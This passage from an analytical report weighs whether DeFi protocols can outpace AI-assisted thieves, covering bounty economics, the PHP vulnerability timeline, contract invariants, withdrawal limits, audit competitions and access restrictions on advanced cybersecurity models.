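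Elastic built an agent and tested it against 3,300 real reports. Elastic says it costs $2 per report and agrees with human reviewers 85 percent of the time. Using it on every report from the first half of 2026 would have cost about $2,800, but it would have disagreed with a person on roughly 200 of them. The agent's value depends on which reports it gets wrong. Passing on a false alarm wastes an hour or two, but dismissing a critical flaw in a contract could lose depositors all their money. If a filter had wrongly closed 2 percent of Immunefi's 837 valid reports, about 17 real flaws would have gone unfixed, probably including two or three critical ones.

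Other measures are meant to stop bad reports before they are sent. In the third quarter, HackerOne began requiring researchers to verify their identity before reporting to a bounty program. This makes it harder for someone who has sent many bad reports to return under a new name. It may also deter the many honest cryptocurrency researchers who prefer to stay anonymous.

Firedancer, a program for running the Solana blockchain, charges 1 SOL, Solana's own currency, for each report, which makes guessing unprofitable. If 1 SOL were worth $100 and the bounty were $5,000, a report with a 1 percent chance of being right would bring in $50 on average, less than the charge. A report with a 20 percent chance would bring in $1,000. The charge is therefore unlikely to deter careful researchers unless they are poor or distrust the people who decide which reports are valid.

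According to HackerOne (2026), companies resolve critical vulnerabilities 61 percent faster than they did two years ago, but their backlog of valid, unfixed flaws has grown by 131 percent.

### The PHP flaw: two weeks to prove, ten to fix

PHP is a programming language used by more than 70 percent of websites, by some estimates. On October 21, 2026, its developers released fixes for two critical flaws that could let an outsider run code on a web server. The flaws prompted Amador to remark that the apocalypse was on schedule, but they were unrelated to cryptocurrency.

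People had noticed the first of the PHP vulnerabilities two years before many headlines credited AI with finding them. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that in 2024 a developer saw signs of the underlying memory problem while fixing an issue that an outside audit had found. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it. The security team drafted several fixes, but each risked breaking existing software or creating new problems, and the team could not agree on one. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure".

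The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on July 30, 2026, through an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. On August 11, a Calif researcher reported a working attack based on the same problem. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security firm Wiz reported another way to attack it on August 24.

The foundation does not say how much of this work people did and how much the models did. OpenAI said that its model ChatGPT Sol helped (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*). Calif also credited another researcher with first discovering the vulnerability and developing an exploit (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The best-supported reading is that people using AI proved within two weeks that an old, half-understood problem was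 dangerous. This ended the argument over whether to accept the drawbacks of a fix.

The fix took another 71 days, even though the foundation made it the top priority and had several people working on it full time. They had to protect a part of PHP that nearly every request passes through, without breaking the extensions that others had written for it. They also had other reports to handle. Between July 1 and mid-October, the PHP team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports as invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, according to Daubois. The team uses an OpenAI model to check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision.

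Details began to circulate on October 20, shortly before the planned end of secrecy. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and the software supplier Chainguard released the fix before the agreed time. The developers brought their own release forward by a day. Greig reported that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw attempted attacks. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive the fix, partly because they run versions that PHP no longer supports.

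Two days after the October release, somebody made another flaw public, and PHP's developers were still preparing a fix for it four weeks later (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). On November 19 they released patches for seven critical vulnerabilities, one of which came from an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

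A DeFi team that can replace its contract has one advantage over PHP's developers: it can protect all its customers in one transaction, while they rely on millions of server owners to install an update. If nobody can replace the contract, its developers can only persuade depositors to withdraw before a thief finds the flaw too.

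## Whether defenders can catch up in three to four years

Amador expected defenders to catch up between mid-2029 and mid-2030, or before mid-2028 if protocols adopt crowdsourced security. Defenders already have most of the tools they need, so the forecast depends mainly on how quickly they adopt those tools and how much protection each one provides. A team that launches a contract next year is in a much better position than a team with an old contract that nobody can change. Better code review will not protect either team against stolen keys.

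### Why attackers gain first

The cost of expert labor once protected most contracts. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) points out that a protocol's team could justify spending more expert time on its own code than a thief could on any single target. AI agents weaken this protection because thieves can now afford to search contracts that probably have no flaw. A thief also needs only one profitable flaw, while defenders must check every warning from their own agents.

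Thieves earn more from a flaw than honest researchers do, too. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, compared a thief with a bounty hunter who scans the same contracts with the same AI agent. They assumed that:

- a scan costs $3;
- one contract in 1,000 has an exploitable flaw;
- each side has an even chance of getting to the flaw first;
- the thief takes the flaw's full value, and the bounty hunter receives 10 percent of it.

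If a flaw is worth V, the thief's expected profit per scan is 0.001 × V ÷ 2 − $3, and the bounty hunter's is 0.001 × 0.1V ÷ 2 − $3. The thief breaks even when flaws are worth $6,000, and the bounty hunter when they are worth $60,000. The gap widens if both spend their earnings on more scans, because a $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 scans, while the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw pays for about 3,300.

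The assumed share of flawed contracts is reasonable, since Anthropic's search in October 2025 found two in 2,849, or 0.07 percent. But the tenfold gap comes entirely from the 10 percent bounty and would be the same at any scanning cost. The calculation also leaves out the thief's risk of arrest and the cost of laundering the money.

The "defender" in Gervais and Zhou's model is a bounty hunter, not the team that runs the protocol. The team can lose everything its customers deposited, so the size of a bounty does not limit what it should spend on searching. It also only has to search its own contracts. Gervais and Zhou conclude that bounties would have to approach the full value of a flaw, or defence would have to become ten times cheaper. That is a good argument against relying on bounty hunters, but a much weaker argument that defenders in general cannot catch up.

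Thieves can also exploit a flaw before anyone repairs it. Anthropic could not reach the developers of either of the two flawed contracts it found in that search. One team did not reply, and the other had left no contact details. A thief exploited the second contract's flaw four days after Anthropic found it.

### What defenders can do that thieves cannot

A protocol's team can search its code for flaws before launch, when the contract holds no money and is still easy to change. It can also give an AI agent its private design documents. Coinbase argued that defenders have less of an advantage when their code is public, but code does not always show what its developers intended. If the documents specify which prices a lending protocol should use, the team's agent can detect that the contract uses different ones, while a thief's agent has to infer the intended prices without the documents.

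Defenders can search for flaws again with each new model, and their repairs accumulate. If they find and fix half of the remaining serious flaws each time, a contract that starts with eight has one left after three rounds. This only works if they finish the repairs before a thief gets the same model, so a delay of a few weeks matters more than small differences in model quality.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, is fairly optimistic that defenders can catch up. Governments, brokers and sellers of hacking tools used to be the most visible buyers of expensive flaws, but AI makes searching for such flaws affordable for defenders with a large body of code. The paper predicts that the bottleneck will move to checking reports and releasing fixes, as it did with PHP. zkSecurity makes the same prediction for the next few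 years.

A mathematical model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) points to a different bottleneck, the speed at which defenders discover flaws. It treats flaws as a queue waiting for repair while the attackers who use them multiply. In one version, the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attackers multiply more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than defenders patch them. In the paper's numerical example, AI speeds up both attackers and defenders. Patching is then fast enough but discovery is not, so the expected number of exploits goes from finite to infinite. The model suits software on millions of computers better than a smart contract, which a thief can usually empty only once.

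DeFi has bottlenecks in both finding and repairing flaws. Many small protocols have nobody looking for flaws, and many old contracts have nobody who can repair them. Speeding up only one of these tasks would leave one of these groups exposed.

Anthropic's forecast resembles Amador's but gives no dates. In a passage about Mythos Preview quoted on the link blog skybrian, the company expects defence to dominate in the long run after a "fraught" transition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is less confident. It warns that new defensive tools can shift the balance between attackers and defenders unpredictably, because tools that detect vulnerabilities also help attackers exploit them.

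### Continuous AI review and repeat audits

In continuous AI review, a team runs AI agents on its code after every change and again whenever a better model comes out. zkSecurity recommends updating the agents after each discovery so they look for the same kind of mistake elsewhere, and using several models where the risk justifies the cost.

The benchmark tests are good evidence that such agents find real flaws. zkSecurity's system found vulnerabilities in CIRCL, Cloudflare's cryptographic library, and in several other projects. It is too early to know whether protocols that use continuous review suffer fewer thefts. Huang and colleagues found that agents are worse at repairing contracts than at finding flaws in them.

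Old contracts need another review even if their code has not changed, because methods for finding vulnerabilities have improved. zkSecurity, which sells audits, considers an audit from three years ago "almost worthless" in most cases and expects live protocols to need new ones regularly.

Past hacks give only limited support to this advice. *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) covers thousands of protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025 and over 300 security breaches. Nearly 80 percent of the hacks happened within six months of launch, when a repeat audit would rarely have been due. If AI is making old contracts easier to hack, that share should have fallen since.

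A repeat audit also helps much less if nobody can change the contract. The team can ask depositors to withdraw, but if it warns them publicly, thieves learn where to look. Neither AI code review nor a repeat audit would normally stop somebody who deceives an employee or steals a key.

### Formal verification and built-in rules

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, a precise statement of what the code must and must not do. A specification for a lending pool might require that no sequence of transactions lets a borrower withdraw collateral while still owing money against it. A proof covers every case the specification allows for, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try.

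A proof shows only that the code meets its specification, which may itself be wrong or incomplete. zkSecurity, which also sells formal verification, warns that a team may prove the wrong statement, leave out an important property, overlook a value that an attacker can control, or connect the verified code to unverified code. For example, if a lending contract's specification assumes that its price feed is accurate, the proof gives no protection against a false price.

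Formal verification is still specialized and expensive. AI can help experts write definitions and complete routine proofs, so zkSecurity expects formal verification to become more practical, but deciding what to prove will remain hard.

An invariant is similar to a specification but takes less work to write. It is a condition that the contract itself checks during each transaction. If the condition fails, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction and the thief gets nothing. For example, a contract that exchanges tokens can refuse any trade that returns much less than the expected amount. The check works even if nobody knows which flaw a thief would use to break the condition.

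In *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested this on 28 past thefts from Ethereum contracts. They wrote one invariant for each contract and replayed the thefts on a copy of the blockchain, and all 28 failed. They also replayed 108,637 earlier transactions to see whether the new rules would have disrupted ordinary customers. The outcome was the same in 98.3 percent of cases. The invariants changed it in 1.4 percent, which could still be a serious nuisance for a busy protocol.

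The perfect score shows that a suitable rule existed in each case, but the developers might not have thought of it. Bobadilla and colleagues had up to eight hours per contract and could read detailed accounts of the theft they were trying to stop. Three automated tools without this advantage together found only two of the 28 rules. Eight of the 28 concerned prices, the type of weakness that auditors seemed to underrate in Beyer's data, so price rules would be a sensible place to start.

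Formal verification and invariants both apply to contract code. If a contract allows an administrator to move funds, a thief who steals that administrator's key may be able to take the funds without breaking any of the contract's rules.

### Pauses, withdrawal limits and control of keys

Other defences are meant to limit losses when a thief gets in. CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security* recommends combining AI audits with pause switches, automatic circuit breakers and gradual launches that cap how much customers can deposit. It argues that defenders have to detect and respond to an attack in under an hour, because an AI agent can write a working exploit in that time.

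Even a response within a few minutes would be too slow to stop many thefts, because the thief needs only one transaction. An automatic limit on withdrawals works whether or not anyone has noticed the theft. Without a limit, a thief could empty a $200 million pool in one transaction. If the pool paid out at most 5 percent of its deposits per hour, the thief could take $10 million in the first hour and just under $20 million in two.

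The same limit would apply to honest depositors, who might have to wait a day or more for their money during a panic. Other protocols that rely on immediate withdrawals could fail. Some teams will therefore set limits too high to help much.

Pauses and withdrawal limits work against both code flaws and stolen keys, unless the thief gets the key that controls them. A timelock helps in that case because changes to a contract take effect only after a set delay from when they are announced. If a thief uses a stolen key to announce a malicious change, depositors have time to withdraw their funds. The delay also applies to urgent repairs, so teams often need a separate way to pause the contract immediately.

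A company has to control its keys and suppliers to prevent operational compromises. It can require several people to approve a transfer on separate devices, restrict what each employee's computer can reach, check software before installing it and avoid depending on a single bridge verifier. The evidence for these precautions comes mostly from victims that neglected them, such as StablR and Kelp DAO. Extra approvals add less protection if one intruder can obtain them all, as the Binance theft suggests.

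Controlling keys and suppliers addresses the cause of most of the losses in 2026, but not flaws in contract code. Of the defences, it has the least to do with AI models that read code. If defenders fixed every contract flaw by 2029 and changed nothing else, thieves could still take billions of dollars a year.

### Whether crowdsourced security would halve the wait

Immunefi calls itself the leading crowdsourced security platform for cryptocurrency, so Amador's remedy largely describes his company's products. But some independent evidence supports the remedy.

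In Landsman and colleagues' first comparison, thieves robbed audited protocols more often than unaudited ones. The audits probably did not cause the thefts, because teams with risky designs have more reason to buy an audit. When the researchers compared similar protocols using several statistical methods, having any audit made no reliable difference. Audits by leading firms were associated with a lower risk of theft. Bounty programs were also associated with a lower risk, and with less severe thefts in the months after adoption.

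Even these methods may not separate the effect of a bounty from other causes. Teams that pay for a bounty are probably more careful in other ways that are hard to measure. Protocols were 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to start a bounty program in the six months after a hack, compared with about 10 percent beforehand. A protocol that has just lost its deposits and fixed the flaw is a poor target for a while, with or without a bounty. The data also come from protocols launched before the current AI models existed. Still, this is better evidence than a count of bugs, because it concerns actual thefts.

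The main evidence for audit competitions is a sales page, Immunefi's *Audit Competitions*. Its headline comparison is an average of 6.2 serious bugs found per competition, against 1.5 per audit.

The medians suggest a smaller advantage. The median competition found two serious bugs, while the median audit found none. One competition found 43 of the 361 serious bugs in the data, or 12 percent. Finding two more serious bugs before launch could still be well worth the money, but a protocol's developers should not expect five more.

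The cost comparison also favors Immunefi. Its figure of roughly $66,000 per serious bug in an audit assumes every audit cost $100,000. Its $6,548 figure for a competition counts only the researchers' rewards, not Immunefi's fee or the time a protocol's team spends on the reports. Three recent competitions each drew between 943 and 1,415 submissions, although Immunefi filters them before the team reviews them.

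Immunefi's most persuasive example is Flare, a blockchain that auditors had examined repeatedly since 2022. A review in April 2025 found no high-severity problems. A month later, 151 researchers in a $125,000 competition sent 633 reports, which revealed nine distinct high-severity bugs. The example avoids some problems of comparing different projects, but the April review concentrated on one component, and Immunefi chose which example to publish.

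Competitions may work mainly by attracting a few exceptional people. One researcher won over $500,000 of the $1.1 million prize pool in a contest for the blockchain project zkSync, according to the security firm Runtime Verification (2024). An open contest is a good way to find such a person when a team doesn't know whom to hire. But Immunefi says dozens of autonomous AI systems now also compete. As these systems improve, a team that runs good agents itself may gain less from a contest than it would have in 2025.

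None of this evidence measures how much sooner crowdsourcing would let defenders catch up. Outside researchers plausibly speed up discovery, especially for small protocols without security staff. They do much less to speed up repairs, and they cannot repair an unchangeable contract. They also rarely prevent operational compromises, because most bounties and competitions concentrate on code. Crowdsourced security is probably worth buying for many protocols, but the claim that it would roughly halve the wait is unsupported.

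### Restrictions on the strongest models

AI companies try to give defenders a head start by restricting who can use their best models for cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic did this with Fable 5 in June 2026 by sending higher-risk queries to a weaker model. The company set these safeguards cautiously, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the weaker model took over in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That average covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security, so an auditor would have met the restriction far more often.

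Working with the US government, Anthropic also offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It planned to give more organizations access later.

By December 2026 access was wider but still required vetting. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organizations can use Mythos 5.2 through verification programs. Security teams can also apply to use the advanced cybersecurity abilities of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

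The main objection is that restrictions also slow defenders, especially in DeFi, where small teams and anonymous researchers do much of the security work. A large exchange can prove its identity and wait for approval, but a pseudonymous researcher may not be able to. Thieves do not need permission to use a stolen account or a model run on their own computer.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues against leaving these decisions to one company, because its limited staff and expertise mean it will miss things. It also questions whether the restricted models are far ahead. The security firm Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published findings with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use.

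If public models are nearly as good as restricted ones, restrictions do little to stop thieves, but they also do little harm to defenders. If the restricted model is much better, restrictions slow defenders more, but keeping the model from thieves is also more valuable. In May 2026 the gap seemed substantial, judging by Mythos Preview's lead in Cheng and colleagues' test. Reproducing a published finding is also easier than making it, because the publication shows where to look.

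Restricting a model to defenders for three months gives a protocol lasting protection only if its team, or somebody working for it, uses the model to find and fix flaws in its contracts during that time. It therefore doesn't help abandoned contracts for long. Restrictions are more useful if AI companies quickly approve auditors and bounty platforms that can search on behalf of many small protocols.

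Restrictions also cannot stop people who run their own models. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* therefore proposes changing the contracts instead. Its system, DeLLMGuard, is meant to make an AI agent work harder to understand a contract, while keeping the source code public for auditors. Like hiding the source code, this may delay attackers, but a better model could make the protection obsolete.

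### What would confirm or refute the forecast

The number of thefts that exploit flawed contracts would be a better test of the forecast than the amount lost, because that number did rise and is closer to what Amador was describing. Total losses depend on a few operational thefts. Losses from flawed contracts show no sharp rise in 2026, so by that measure defenders may never have fallen behind, and the forecast would appear to have come true already.

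The thresholds in this table are a proposal, since "catching up" has no agreed definition. Results between them would leave the forecast undecided.

| By | Measure | Supports the forecast | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | Contract thefts from protocols that use bounties or audit competitions | Back to the 2025 rate, and clearly below the rate for similar protocols without them | Still at the 2026 rate, or no lower than for similar protocols |
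| Mid-2028 | Critical flaws reported for each one exploited during 2027 | More than in 2025 | Fewer than in 2026 |
| Mid-2030 | Contract exploits in six months, by TRM Labs' current rules | Fewer than half of the 125 in the first half of 2026 | 125 or more |
| Mid-2030 | Contract thefts in the weeks after a major model release | No increase after several releases in a row | An increase after most releases |

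The 2028 tests apply only to the shorter forecast, which depends on protocols adopting crowdsourced security. If few adopt it, that forecast will remain untested. If thefts fall just as much among protocols that don't adopt it as among those that do, defenders will have caught up early, but not because of Amador's remedy.

Laboratories will probably release many more AI models by 2030, so defenders could reduce thefts for six months and then fall behind again when the next model arrives. To catch up for good, they would have to find and fix the flaws in their contracts before thieves could use each new model.

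Thefts could also fall without better defence, for example if DeFi shrinks or thieves run out of old contracts worth robbing. Dividing the number of thefts by the number of contracts that hold a meaningful amount of money, separately for old and new contracts, would allow for this. Better defence should lower the rate among new contracts. If the rate falls only among old ones, thieves may have already emptied the easiest targets.

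Separate rates would also show whether one date makes sense for all of DeFi. Three to four years looks pessimistic for new contracts, because teams can already check them with strong models and delay launch until they have made repairs. An old contract that nobody can change may be impossible to repair, and its depositors' money will remain at risk until they withdraw it or a thief takes it.
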